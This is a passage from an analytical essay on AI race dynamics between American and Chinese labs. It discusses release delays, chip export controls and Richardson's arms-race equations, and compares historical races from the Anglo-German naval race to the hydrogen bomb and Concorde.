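This calculation works for a single cut, but not for a fixed ceiling. If American computing power stayed at one level while China's doubled every year, the American advantage would be gone in four years. The calculation also doesn't cover a ban on automated research. If AI soon does most of the work of improving AI, a country that gave up automated research while its rival continued could lose its lead quickly, whatever chips it had.

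Under the second policy, labs keep developing at full speed but wait longer to release each new model. Suppose the best American models are two months ahead of the released American ones, and Chinese models are seven months behind the released ones, so the true gap is nine months. American labs then delay each release by another six months. If China depends completely on released American models, the true gap grows to 15 months. If China doesn't depend on them at all, the true gap stays at nine months, but Chinese models are now only one month behind the released American ones.

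ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the true gap between American and Chinese AI, and perhaps widen it. The delays could still cause a political problem, since newspapers might report that China had nearly caught up when nothing had changed inside the labs. American companies would lose some revenue, though ChinaTalk doesn't think it would necessarily go to Chinese companies.

As ChinaTalk acknowledges, a release delay isn't pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before. It gives testers more time before the public gets a model but does little to reduce the danger from models that labs run internally. It would also lengthen the lag that makes secret racing tempting in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so without outside evaluators it could make a real slowdown harder to agree on later.

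### Whether any lead will feel large enough

A government could accept all of these calculations and still refuse to slow down. Qian argues that the obstacle is more psychological than technical. Tests have shown China behind for the past year, yet Americans keep finding reasons to think it is about to win. She finds most of these reasons irrelevant to which country leads at the frontier.

China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but industry uses almost two thirds of what China consumes, and power doesn't help a lab that lacks chips. A few prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the web, and labs in both countries train largely on the same Western text, which weakens the claim that China has more data. *Safety Features for a Centralised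 AGI Project* (2025) finds evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress in the past.

Qian's argument is strongest for a slowdown of some months, because China can't turn its electricity and talent into a lead that fast. It might do so over a slowdown lasting most of a decade, since by then it may be making enough of its own chips to use its electricity.

A cautious government has some reason to want a longer lead than it seems to have. Estimates of the lead run from three months to more than a year, and officials who fear defeat will plan on the lowest. Better private tests, run on unreleased models where possible, would reduce this uncertainty. They wouldn't help if a government wants the largest lead possible, which is what Amodei asks for. He wants the extra lead as "breathing room" for pacing, but unless a government says in advance how much of it they will use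 for safety, it can put off slowing down forever.

### What export controls do to the race

Chip controls are the main tool for extending America's lead. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies advanced computing power beyond the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that computing power rented abroad makes up about a fifth of China's total and a third of what it can use to train frontier models.

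In ChinaTalk's model, every tenth of this rented supply that the rule actually stops sets China's frontier computing power back by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. Enforcement is uncertain because intermediaries have already helped Chinese firms get round earlier controls. The rule also exempts systems that only recommend content and doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States.

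The effects may already be visible. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but one source told Reuters that the new rules could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its computing power abroad. Tencent's president has said its model training will slow.

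If the rule did set China back six months in computing power, and this led to an equal delay in capability, China would have to make up 19.5 months without drafting behind America. America could then run at half speed for 39 months before China caught up, instead of 27. Controls can therefore give America more time for pacing.

American export controls also give China a reason to hurry. Before the first broad controls in October 2022, Chinese suppliers had less than 10% of China's market for AI chips. Three years later they had nearly 50%, according to Harvard Kennedy School. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner 2024) reports that China announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry in 2024. Beijing has even blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which America is willing to sell, so that Chinese companies will buy domestic chips.

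The controls can't explain all of this, because the 2024 fund was the third in a decade and China wanted its own chip industry before America cut it off. Progress is slow in places. The memory maker CXMT can use only a fifth of the advanced memory it produces, according to the Hindustan Times article *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. But if the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking at all, the longer lead they give America now will be harder to keep. Paul Triolo, a consultant who studies Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese chips can support long training runs.

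Werner fears that the more often Americans say that whoever comes second in AI will be subjugated, the more reason China's leaders will have to believe it. They would then either speed up their own AI development or try to stop the leading country, perhaps by disrupting chip production in Taiwan. Triolo makes a similar argument in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* and adds that export controls block cooperation on safety, since no global agreement can work without China.

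So far, there is much better evidence of this reaction in chips than in superintelligence. Four years after the first controls, China is clearly hurrying to make its own processors, but outside observers still don't see a state programme to build superintelligence first. That could change if Beijing came to share Washington's view of what coming second would mean. If the American government slowed its own labs while tightening the controls, it would send Beijing conflicting signals, and the response to Amodei's essay suggests that Beijing would pay more attention to the controls.

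## Measuring whether an arms race is driven by the rival

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the growth of China's chip industry is a reaction to American export controls. Researchers who study military arms races have worked on the same problem for a century. Many start from a pair of equations by the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson. The economist Ron Smith reviews how researchers have used them since in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020).

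### Richardson's equations

Let *x* be the arms of state A and *y* the arms of state B. Richardson wrote:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two states' arms grow. A adds arms in proportion to B's (with constant *k*) and cuts back in proportion to the burden of its own (with constant *a*). The constant *g* is what A would add even if B had no arms, for example because of an old grievance. For B, the corresponding constants are *l*, *b* and *h*.

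Suppose the states are identical, with *a* = 0.2, *k* = 0.1 and *g* = 1. Each settles at 10. At that level A adds 1 because of B's arms and 1 because of the constant, and its own burden takes away 2. If neither state reacted to the other, each would settle at 5, where a burden of 1 cancels the constant. So half of the level comes from the rivalry. For identical states that share is always *k*/*a*, as long as the race settles at all:

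| Reaction to the rival (*k*), with *a* = 0.2 and *g* = 1 | Level each side reaches | Level without the reaction | Share due to the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.15 | 20 | 5 | 75% |
| 0.2 or more | No limit | 5 | – |

The race settles only if *ab* is greater than *kl*, or, for identical states, if *a* is greater than *k*. In the example, one extra unit of arms in A eventually leads B to hold half a unit more, which leads A to hold a quarter of a unit more, and so on, with the additions shrinking toward zero. If *k* is greater than *a*, each addition is larger than the one before, and arms grow without limit.

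Without a grievance (*g* = 0), the race in the example dies out, as both states' arms shrink by about 10% a year. Rivals who only respond to each other's arms will disarm when the burden outweighs the reaction, so if the race continues, something else must be driving it. If the reaction is stronger than the burden, the race continues even without a grievance.

An unstable race can also end in disarmament. If *k* = 0.3, *a* = 0.2 and *g* = −1 (each state has some goodwill towards the other), the turning point is 10. Two states that start above it arm forever, and two that start below it disarm completely. As in the assurance game, identical states can reach very different outcomes.

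Restraint by one side also leads the other to arm less. If A stops reacting in the original example, it falls to 5, and B falls from 10 to 7.5 even though B's own attitude hasn't changed. Adding rivals makes a race harder to contain. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable. With *k* = 0.12 and *a* = 0.2, two states settle but three don't, because each now reacts to two others, and twice 0.12 is more than 0.2. By the same arithmetic, two AI labs might settle at a steady pace while five equally reactive ones keep speeding up.

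The share *k*/*a* is a minimum for what the rivalry contributes, because it covers only the reaction to the rival, and part of *g* may be a grievance against that rival. For example, if an American official would race China however slowly China went, his hurry counts toward *g*, but it would still fade if China disappeared.

Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He also did not specify whether *x* stood for money, warships or hostility, which makes the equations easy to apply and hard to refute.

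### What the data show

Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, which he took as support for the model. But it would follow the same pattern if two countries' budgets each grew by 5% a year for domestic reasons, or if both countries were arming against a third. Economists call it an identification problem when different causes produce the same data.

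Later researchers tried to estimate *k* by testing whether a state spends more after its rival does. They had to choose a measure of arms, an exchange rate, a delay and a list of other influences such as national income, and the result often depended on these choices. A state's budget last year also predicts its budget this year so well that the rival's spending has little left to explain. If a test finds no effect, the theory may be wrong or one of the choices may be, and a researcher who finds an effect may have tried many versions until one agreed with what he already believed.

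Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, conclude that how strongly countries react to each other is unlikely to stay constant and that a two-country model is often too narrow. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, report that the results for the United States and the Soviet Union are ambiguous and vary with the form of the equation.

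India and Pakistan provide some of the best statistical evidence for Richardson's pattern. Their spending fitted a stable process of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997, but the fit broke down around the time both became openly nuclear powers. The earlier result is also disputed, because it disappears in another analysis that includes the level of hostility between the two countries. The Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Arms "Race" in South Asia* (2012) used missile tests since 1998 to argue that India and Pakistan have very different goals and aren't in an arms race. India also has China to consider, so it may build a missile that alarms Pakistan without having Pakistan in mind.

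Dunne and colleagues also examined 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. Rivals' military spending had only a small effect on a country's own spending, and they couldn't distinguish that effect from zero. The spending of all the countries that mattered to its security, friendly or not, had a clear positive effect. They suggest that governments may be copying their neighbours' latest equipment whether or not they feel threatened. Events that worry a whole region could produce the same pattern.

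These results show that two hostile countries arming at the same time is poor evidence that either is arming because of the other. Rivals may still react to each other, however. The sample mostly covers years after the Cold War, and the main estimates assume that every country reacts equally strongly, so the average could hide a few intense races.

### Wohlstetter's challenge

In *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter questioned whether the superpowers were racing at all. Many critics of the Pentagon believed that it regularly overestimated Soviet plans, built too much in response, and so provoked the Soviet Union to build more. Wohlstetter compared 51 predictions from the defence secretaries' annual reports to Congress with the missiles and bombers that the Soviet Union later deployed. Soviet deployments exceeded the middle of the predicted range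 in 49 cases and the top in 42. On average, the number of intercontinental missiles grew three times as much as the middle prediction.

The 51 predictions come from about ten reports on four kinds of weapon, so they aren't independent tests, and one mistaken belief could have made many of them wrong. Still, they are hard to reconcile with a habit of exaggerating Soviet numbers.

In the sequel, *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, Wohlstetter showed that inflation-adjusted American spending on strategic forces had fallen from over $19 billion in the peak years between 1956 and 1961 to $6.8 billion in 1974. The total explosive power of American warheads had fallen by more than half from its peak. Soviet spending rose roughly in line with the Soviet economy. He called this a competition, but thought it a stretch to call it a race when the two sides were moving in different directions.

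He also denied that a larger threat always brings a larger response. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of the 1960s, decided against a thick missile shield for American cities because the Soviet Union could build enough missiles to overwhelm it. In the 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on air defences partly because it underestimated future Soviet rockets. In Richardson's terms, *k* can be negative when a country sees no hope of catching up.

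*Foreign Policy*, which published both articles, also printed replies. Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone objected that few analysts believed in "invariable" overestimation, and that Wohlstetter had counted missiles but ignored their quality. The Pentagon had expected the Soviets to have accurate missiles with several separately aimed warheads sooner than they did. An article in *The New York Review of Books* claimed that the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the official worst case. The claim contradicts Wohlstetter's figures if it refers to the number of missiles, but it could be true of their quality.

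Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, gave the most useful example. In the early 1960s, American officials expected the Soviet Union to build about 2,000 long-range missile interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. Partly for that reason, the United States put multiple warheads on its missiles. The Soviet Union then judged that its planned defences wouldn't work against so many warheads, and by 1974 it had deployed fewer than 100 interceptors. A regression of one side's stock of weapons on the other's would probably miss both reactions, because the United States was responding to weapons that were mostly never built, and the Soviet Union responded by building less.

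Paul C. Warnke, another former Pentagon official, replied in a 1975 article, "Apes on a Treadmill". According to his grandson's account, *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (2019), Warnke didn't dispute the figures. He thought the superpowers were copying each other's weapons in pursuit of an advantage neither could use, and that America should pause some programmes and see whether the Soviet Union did the same.

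Wohlstetter's budget figures are strong evidence against an endless spiral, but weaker evidence that the rival didn't matter. In the worked example, arms stay at 10 every year, yet half of them exist because of the rivalry. American spending could have fallen after 1961 and still been far higher than it would have been without the Soviet Union. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but observed that each superpower was "almost desperately attentive" to the other's programmes.

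The dispute has continued because each answer supports a different policy. Restraint may be reciprocated if the rival is arming in reaction, but it gives the rival an advantage if not. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), which set out to update Wohlstetter's and Gray's work, complains that critics routinely use the theory of action and reaction to oppose American weapons. The two camps in the AI debate disagree about China in a similar way.

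### Pressure from inside the state

If the rival explains only part of a race, domestic interests may explain much of the rest. Les Aspin, then a congressman, said in 1974 that the Pentagon's real competition was "the Army vs. the Navy" and never the Soviet Union. The political scientist James Kurth noticed in the early 1970s that American aircraft makers tended to get a new contract at about the time an old production line was ending, which kept the factory open whatever the Soviet Union was doing. Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, blamed the weapons laboratories, whose scientists thought of new warheads before any general asked for them.

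An organisation's interests can also shape what it regards as a threat. Soon after Sputnik, analysts working for the US Navy argued for aiming long-range missiles at cities, because trying to destroy Soviet missiles would take almost unlimited forces. They added that the burden of national policy would then fall on "ships and soldiers". Wohlstetter, who quotes their study, thinks the analysts were able but partly reflected the Navy's interests.

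He grants that such interests matter, but denies that they must drive spending up. Other parts of a government compete for the same money, some officials have the job of cutting budgets, and large organisations often resist new technology. American strategic budgets fell for more than a decade even though the military services, contractors and laboratories all still existed.

Domestic pressure and rivalry can also reinforce each other. In Richardson's equations, a contractor that makes cuts politically difficult lowers *a*, the restraining effect of a state's own arms. If *a* falls from 0.2 to 0.15 in the worked example, each side's level doubles from 10 to 20. If neither side reacted to the other, the level would rise only from 5 to 6.7. Because the contractor adds far more arms when there is a rival, no single percentage describes its share of the blame. Gan's calculation for the AI labs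 has the same problem.

### Britain and Germany before 1914

The naval race between Britain and Germany offers much better evidence that states react to a rival than most statistical work does, because the ships were easy to count and the British government announced how it would respond. Germany's navy laws of 1898 and 1900 provided for a fleet of 38 battleships. Admiral Tirpitz, who designed the programme, wanted the fleet to be strong enough that even if the British navy defeated it, the British would be too damaged to face anyone else.

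In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and better armed that it made all earlier ones obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany began building the same type, and in 1908 it raised its programme to four large warships a year. These are the battleships and battlecruisers of the new kind in each year's programme, leaving out those that other parts of the British Empire paid for:

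| Year | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908 | 4 | 2 |
| 1909 | 4 | 8 |
| 1910 | 4 | 5 |
| 1911 | 4 | 5 |
| 1912 | 2 | 4 |
| 1913 | 3 | 5 |

Britain went from two ships to eight, though the Admiralty had asked for only six, after a public panic over reports that Germany was secretly building faster than its law allowed. Germany finished its ships roughly on the published schedule, so Britain was partly reacting to extra ships that Germany never built.

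Britain had long aimed to match the next two largest navies combined. In 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister for the navy, replaced that with a rule based on Germany's navy alone. Britain would keep 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany's existing law provided for, and build two ships for every one Germany added to it. Few governments have stated their *k* so openly. Churchill also proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, in which Germany would drop its three ships and Britain its five.

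If Britain had kept to two or three ships a year after 1908, it would have ordered 10 to 15 between 1909 and 1913 instead of 27. As a rough estimate, then, the reaction to Germany accounts for about half of the British programme, and probably more, because Britain already had Germany in mind in 1907 and 1908.

Germany reacted much less to the number of British ships. Its programme stayed at four ships a year after Britain ordered eight, because a law had already set that rate. German shipbuilders, steelmakers and a large popular navy league strongly supported the law. But Germany was also building against Britain from the start, so an equation that measured only yearly responses would show a small reaction and leave out the rivalry that motivated the whole fleet.

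The race largely ended before the war, without a treaty. Talks in 1912 failed because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and Germany didn't accept Britain's proposal to pause shipbuilding. But the ships had become very expensive, the German parliament was reluctant to raise taxes, and Germany's generals wanted the money for an army that could fight France and Russia. In 1913 Tirpitz said he could accept a ratio of 16 British ships to 10 German ones. When the war began in August 1914, Britain had about 29 of the new ships and Germany about 17.

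Supporters of the stay-ahead view could fairly cite this case, in which the leader outbuilt its challenger until the challenger gave up. The strategy worked partly because Germany needed the money more urgently elsewhere and because having a slightly inferior fleet was disappointing but not disastrous. It did not keep Britain safe for long, since the two countries were at war within 18 months.

### Running the test on AI developers

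To estimate *k* for an AI lab, researchers would need to know what the lab planned before a rival's move and what it did afterwards. The most useful records would be monthly figures for the computing power each lab uses for capability research and for safety, when it starts and finishes training its main models, and its original and revised schedules. Public release dates show little of this, but outside evaluators working inside the labs could collect these records and publish them after a delay.

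Better records alone wouldn't solve the identification problem, because a new generation of chips, a published method or a rush of investment can speed up every lab at once, which can look like labs reacting to each other. Researchers would do better to study events that disrupt one lab for reasons specific to it, such as a fire at a data centre or a security failure. If OpenAI had to stop for three months and Google then postponed a training run, that would be good evidence that Google had been hurrying because of OpenAI. The pauses of 2026 were events of this kind, but they were short and the rivals' schedules are secret.

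The same method could separate the effect of a foreign rival from that of a domestic one. The American chip rule of November 2026 may delay some Chinese labs but not others, depending on how much computing power they rent abroad. If American labs changed their plans when the affected Chinese models were delayed, that would show they were reacting to China. Collecting enough cases would take years, and by then the labs' reactions might have changed, as India's and Pakistan's seem to have done.

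Spending is the easiest figure to find, but it would mislead in several ways. Green points out in *Economics of the Arms Race* that military budgets don't capture improvements in the weapons. American strategic spending fell by almost two thirds while missiles became far more accurate, and an AI lab that discovers a cheaper training method can likewise speed up while spending less. A lab can also race without spending more, by moving staff and chips from safety to capability research. Nor does spending necessarily fall when a lab slows down, since Anthropic still owed money for its computers when it delayed its next model. And much of what labs spend on computing serves customers, so a boom in their demand can look like a race for superintelligence.

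The equations themselves may also fit AI poorly. Richardson assumed that a state's existing arms slow its further buildup because they are a burden. But a capable AI system can help build the next one, and its revenue can pay for it, so a lab's progress may speed up its further growth. In that case *a* is negative. With *a* = −0.05, a lab grows by at least 5% a year and keeps accelerating, even if *k* is zero or it has no rivals left.

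## Past races in which the rival was absent, misjudged or dropped out

Outsiders can't yet see how AI labs respond when a rival stumbles, but the records of several older races are open. Historians can use them to compare what people believed about a rival with what it was doing, and to see when they learned the truth and whether the work then slowed down. In *Are you really in a race?*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2022) did this for two American projects, the atomic bomb of the 1940s and the long-range missiles of the late 1950s. He concluded that in both cases the United States was racing at full speed while its rival was not.

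### Races that outlived the rival

The scientists who urged America to build an atomic bomb feared, with good reason, that Germany would get one first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by August 1939 the German army had a research programme on its uses, including explosives, according to The New York Review of Books. But in June 1942 Germany's leaders decided against a full-scale effort. Their experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed its scarce workers and materials for other weapons. The historian David Holloway, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), cites an estimate that about 1,000 people worked on the whole German project. America's Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 at its peak.

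British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get an atomic bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), but they made no great effort to tell their American colleagues, who didn't accept what they were told. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found German papers in Strasbourg that largely settled the matter.

One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project. In *Rotblat Account*, he explains that he had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb, so he had no reason to stay once Germany had none. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, and security officers forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He gathered from conversations with them why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared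 for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

The project didn't slow down. Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, the first test followed ten weeks later, and in August America dropped two bombs on Japan. CERN Courier notes that few people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had questioned continuing, although they knew Japan lacked the resources to build one. By then the bomb had other purposes. The committee that supervised the project had discussed a Japanese target as early as May 1943. Rotblat recalls General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge. Fear of Germany therefore explains the project's start much better than its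 completion.

The German scientists felt no such pressure, because they thought they were winning. Bernstein and Cassidy describe how the scientists the Allies had detained believed they were far ahead until they heard about Hiroshima.

The United States began its bomb project to race Germany, which soon gave up the race. Belfield thinks it plausible that fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, but this is speculative. Holloway points out that Britain had also decided to build a bomb in 1941, and that the Soviet Union had a small project from 1942 and physicists who could have built a bomb without help from spies, though more slowly. But Holloway's account supports Belfield's view that the American project spurred the Soviet one. In early 1945 the Soviet project was about as small as the German one. Stalin turned it into a crash programme after Hiroshima, and by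 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, mostly miners and builders.

Belfield doesn't blame the scientists for starting the project, since they could not know in 1942 what Hitler had decided. A reader who replied to his essay goes further and argues that the risk of a Nazi monopoly justified the project whatever the intelligence later showed. That is a good defence of starting, but it doesn't explain why almost all of them stayed after 1944.

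The "missile gap" was a more public mistake. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik. By the summer of 1958, the CIA and the US Air Force expected the Soviets to have several hundred such missiles by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the 1960s. A few hundred might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was working on the problem at RAND. He and a colleague doubted they would live to collect a pension, so they didn't join RAND's generous plan.

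Satellite photographs ended the missile gap scare in 1961. In June, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers, and in September they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. Ellsberg remembers the true number as four, compared with about 40 American missiles. Belfield gives four as the June estimate, which seems to be a mistake. By any of these figures, the feared Soviet force did not exist.

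America kept building anyway. By 1967 it had 1,054 intercontinental missiles, about 26 times as many as in 1961, and another 656 missiles on submarines. According to David Halberstam's history *The Best and the Brightest*, White House advisers concluded that 450 of the new Minuteman missiles would be enough. McNamara, the defence secretary, agreed but asked for 950 because he thought Congress would "murder" him if he asked for fewer. The Air Force wanted about 3,000, so the better intelligence may have kept the total down. In 1967 McNamara gave another reason, saying that America had more weapons than it needed because in 1961 he had to allow for what the Soviet Union might build next.

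The Soviet Union eventually built intercontinental missiles in large numbers. In 1972 it agreed with the United States to freeze them at 1,618 Soviet and 1,054 American launchers. Wohlstetter showed that American officials, after first overestimating the Soviet build-up, underestimated it for much of the decade before the agreement.

Belfield suggests that the missile gap brought these missiles forward by around five years. That estimate seems too high, because President Eisenhower had given them the highest national priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. The scare probably had more effect on how many missiles America built than on when it first had them.

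### Whether the other side would return restraint

Everyone in the debate over the hydrogen bomb agreed that the United States had a rival. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. By then, American physicists had worked on the theory of the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, for seven years without giving it high priority. Within weeks of the Soviet test, members of Congress, several physicists and one of the five atomic energy commissioners were demanding a crash programme to build it. The commissioners wrote in a memorandum, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they had been reviewing their entire programme since the Soviet explosion.

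The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), whether to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. The eight scientists at the meeting, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All eight opposed making that effort, but they disagreed about how far the decision should depend on the Soviet Union.

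Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted America to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They warned that it might become a "weapon of genocide" and hoped that American restraint would set an example. If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they thought America could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

In 1949, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed that America invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They saw no need for inspectors, because America could probably detect a test from a distance. Both men served on the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, whose report says some members wanted America's own commitment to depend on the Soviet reply.

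President Truman rejected the advice not to develop the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told him that a Soviet monopoly of the weapon "would be intolerable" and that American restraint would not prevent it. The final meeting lasted seven minutes, according to an account in The New York Review of Books by McGeorge Bundy, who later advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on national security. Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" When told that they could, he said that America had no choice.

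Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), argues that America could safely have waited. York had been the first director of a laboratory that the government founded in 1952 to speed up work on the bomb. He supposes that America holds back, the Soviet Union ignores this, and America starts its own crash programme only after the Soviet test of August 1953, which used some fusion fuel but was much less powerful than a true hydrogen bomb. He then estimates when each country would have tested the real thing:

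| First test of a true hydrogen bomb | What happened | America waits, worst plausible case | America waits, most probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| Soviet Union | November 1955 | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 |

Even in the worst case, America and the Soviet Union would have developed the hydrogen bomb within a few months of each other. York thinks this gap would hardly have mattered, because a country usually needs several years to get from a first test to a large stock of weapons. America would also have had many more atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton model it tested in 1952. In return for the risk, it would have gained a chance that Eisenhower and Khrushchev would agree to do without the hydrogen bomb, though York put that chance at much less than even.

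The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought American restraint would have achieved nothing. EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes his view that Soviet leaders would have seen it as either "a clever feint" or stupidity, and would have gone ahead in either case. In June 1948, before Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, a Soviet group began studying whether such a weapon was feasible, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*.

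Sakharov's testimony is strong evidence against the hope that Stalin would follow an American example, and Bundy notes that Oppenheimer and his allies never gave solid reasons for that hope. But it doesn't refute York, because he assumes in both his scenarios that the Soviet Union goes ahead. His case depends on how quickly the Soviets would have succeeded if America had not gone first. He thinks the American test of 1952 showed Soviet scientists that a better design existed, and that its fallout may have given them clues.

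Soviet physicists found the decisive idea for the hydrogen bomb three years after the Americans, and Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* questions whether they found it independently. If they learned it from the Americans, an American delay would have slowed them down; otherwise, York's worst case is more realistic. ChinaTalk's argument about drafting depends on the same kind of uncertainty.

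Bundy accepts York's technical argument, but he thinks the political damage to any president would have been enormous if America had held back and the Soviet Union had then seemed to make a breakthrough. He regrets that nobody gave Truman the option of proposing that both countries refrain from large thermonuclear tests. Each could have detected the other's tests from its own territory, and neither could have been sure its weapon worked without testing it. Fermi and Rabi had something similar in mind, but no official developed the idea, and neither government ever raised the subject with the other. Stalin might well have refused. But Sakharov's testimony was about America giving up the bomb by itself, so it doesn't settle how Stalin would have responded to an offer that bound both sides.

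America did renounce a weapon by itself 20 years later, when President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that it would end its biological weapons programme. The government destroyed its stocks. In 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty that banned such weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history.

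Belfield treats the Soviet biological weapons program as another mistaken race. Soviet officials believed that America was ahead in genetics and would cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention, which was at least part of why they cheated themselves. In the 1960s, American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports about American chemical weapons, and this may have encouraged the mistake. But Soviet biologists had their own reasons to support the program. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious member of the Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would produce new weapons, and military money helped rebuild a science that Stalin had nearly destroyed.

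Soviet inspectors, including Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet biological weapons programme, visited the American sites in December 1991. Alibek saw that the Americans had told the truth about ending their own programme 22 years earlier, but he later wrote that his superiors still wanted the inspectors to report the opposite. If Soviet leaders sincerely feared American cheating, inspections in the 1970s might have reassured them. But if they mainly wanted an advantage, or if the programme's managers wanted to keep their budgets, inspections would have had to expose the Soviet programme.

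America lost little by its restraint, since it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The six advisers of 1949 had made the same argument about the hydrogen bomb. In both cases America could safely stop first, whether or not its rival did.

### Races that lost their purpose

The race to the Moon slowed when the rival fell behind. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man into space, and six weeks later Kennedy proposed landing an American on the Moon by the end of the decade. In November 1962 he told James Webb, the head of NASA, in private that the programme had to be about beating the Russians, because otherwise America shouldn't be spending so much money. "I'm not that interested in space," he said, on a recording that the Kennedy Library released in 2001.

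America was racing to the Moon alone for the first three years. Soviet leaders did not approve a Moon landing programme until August 1964, and then underfunded it. The programme's giant rocket failed on all four of its test flights between 1969 and 1972.

NASA's share of federal spending peaked at 4.4% in 1966, then fell to 2.3% by 1969, the year of the first Moon landing, and to about 1% by 1975. The end of the race with the Soviet Union was only one cause. NASA had finished building most of its launch sites and factories by 1966, and the war in Vietnam and new social programmes needed money. But these other causes don't fully explain why the programme shrank after the landing. NASA cancelled the last three planned Moon missions although it had already built their rockets, and Nixon turned down proposals to go on to Mars. The last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972. Few politicians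 wanted to pay for more missions once there was no rival to beat.

Kennedy had also tried to end the contest by agreement. He suggested a joint flight to Khrushchev in June 1961 and proposed a joint expedition to the Moon in a speech to the United Nations in September 1963. Khrushchev gave no formal answer. After Kennedy's death, Congress, which had been paying for a victory over the Soviet Union, barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent. NASA carried on with the landing Kennedy had promised. The episode shows that a national leader can want to cooperate with a rival, but also that other people may be paying for the project because of the rivalry.

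America dropped out of the race to build a supersonic airliner while its rivals were ahead. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, and the Soviet Union was working on the Tupolev Tu-144. Kennedy announced an American competitor in June 1963, a day after Pan American had taken options on Concorde. He was reacting to a real and visible rival. The Tu-144 first flew at the end of 1968 and Concorde two months later, when Boeing had not yet built a prototype.

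Supporters of an American supersonic airliner warned that without it the country would lose its lead in aviation, along with jobs and exports, but Congress cut off funding in March 1971. Opponents objected to the noise, the sonic boom, possible damage to the atmosphere and the cost, and the airlines weren't enthusiastic. At worst, losing this race would have meant buying some foreign aircraft, and even that didn't happen. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, and the Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year.

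Britain and France continued with Concorde after America's exit. Their 1962 agreement contained no right to withdraw, and when the British government wanted to cancel the project in 1964, it found that leaving would be very expensive. By 1971 the two countries had invested so much money and pride in the aircraft that they no longer needed an American competitor as a reason to continue.

### Scientists who paused together

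In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into the DNA of another. Some of them worried about putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that can live in the human gut. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. Several signers were among the leaders of the field and had the most to lose if others carried on with the experiments.

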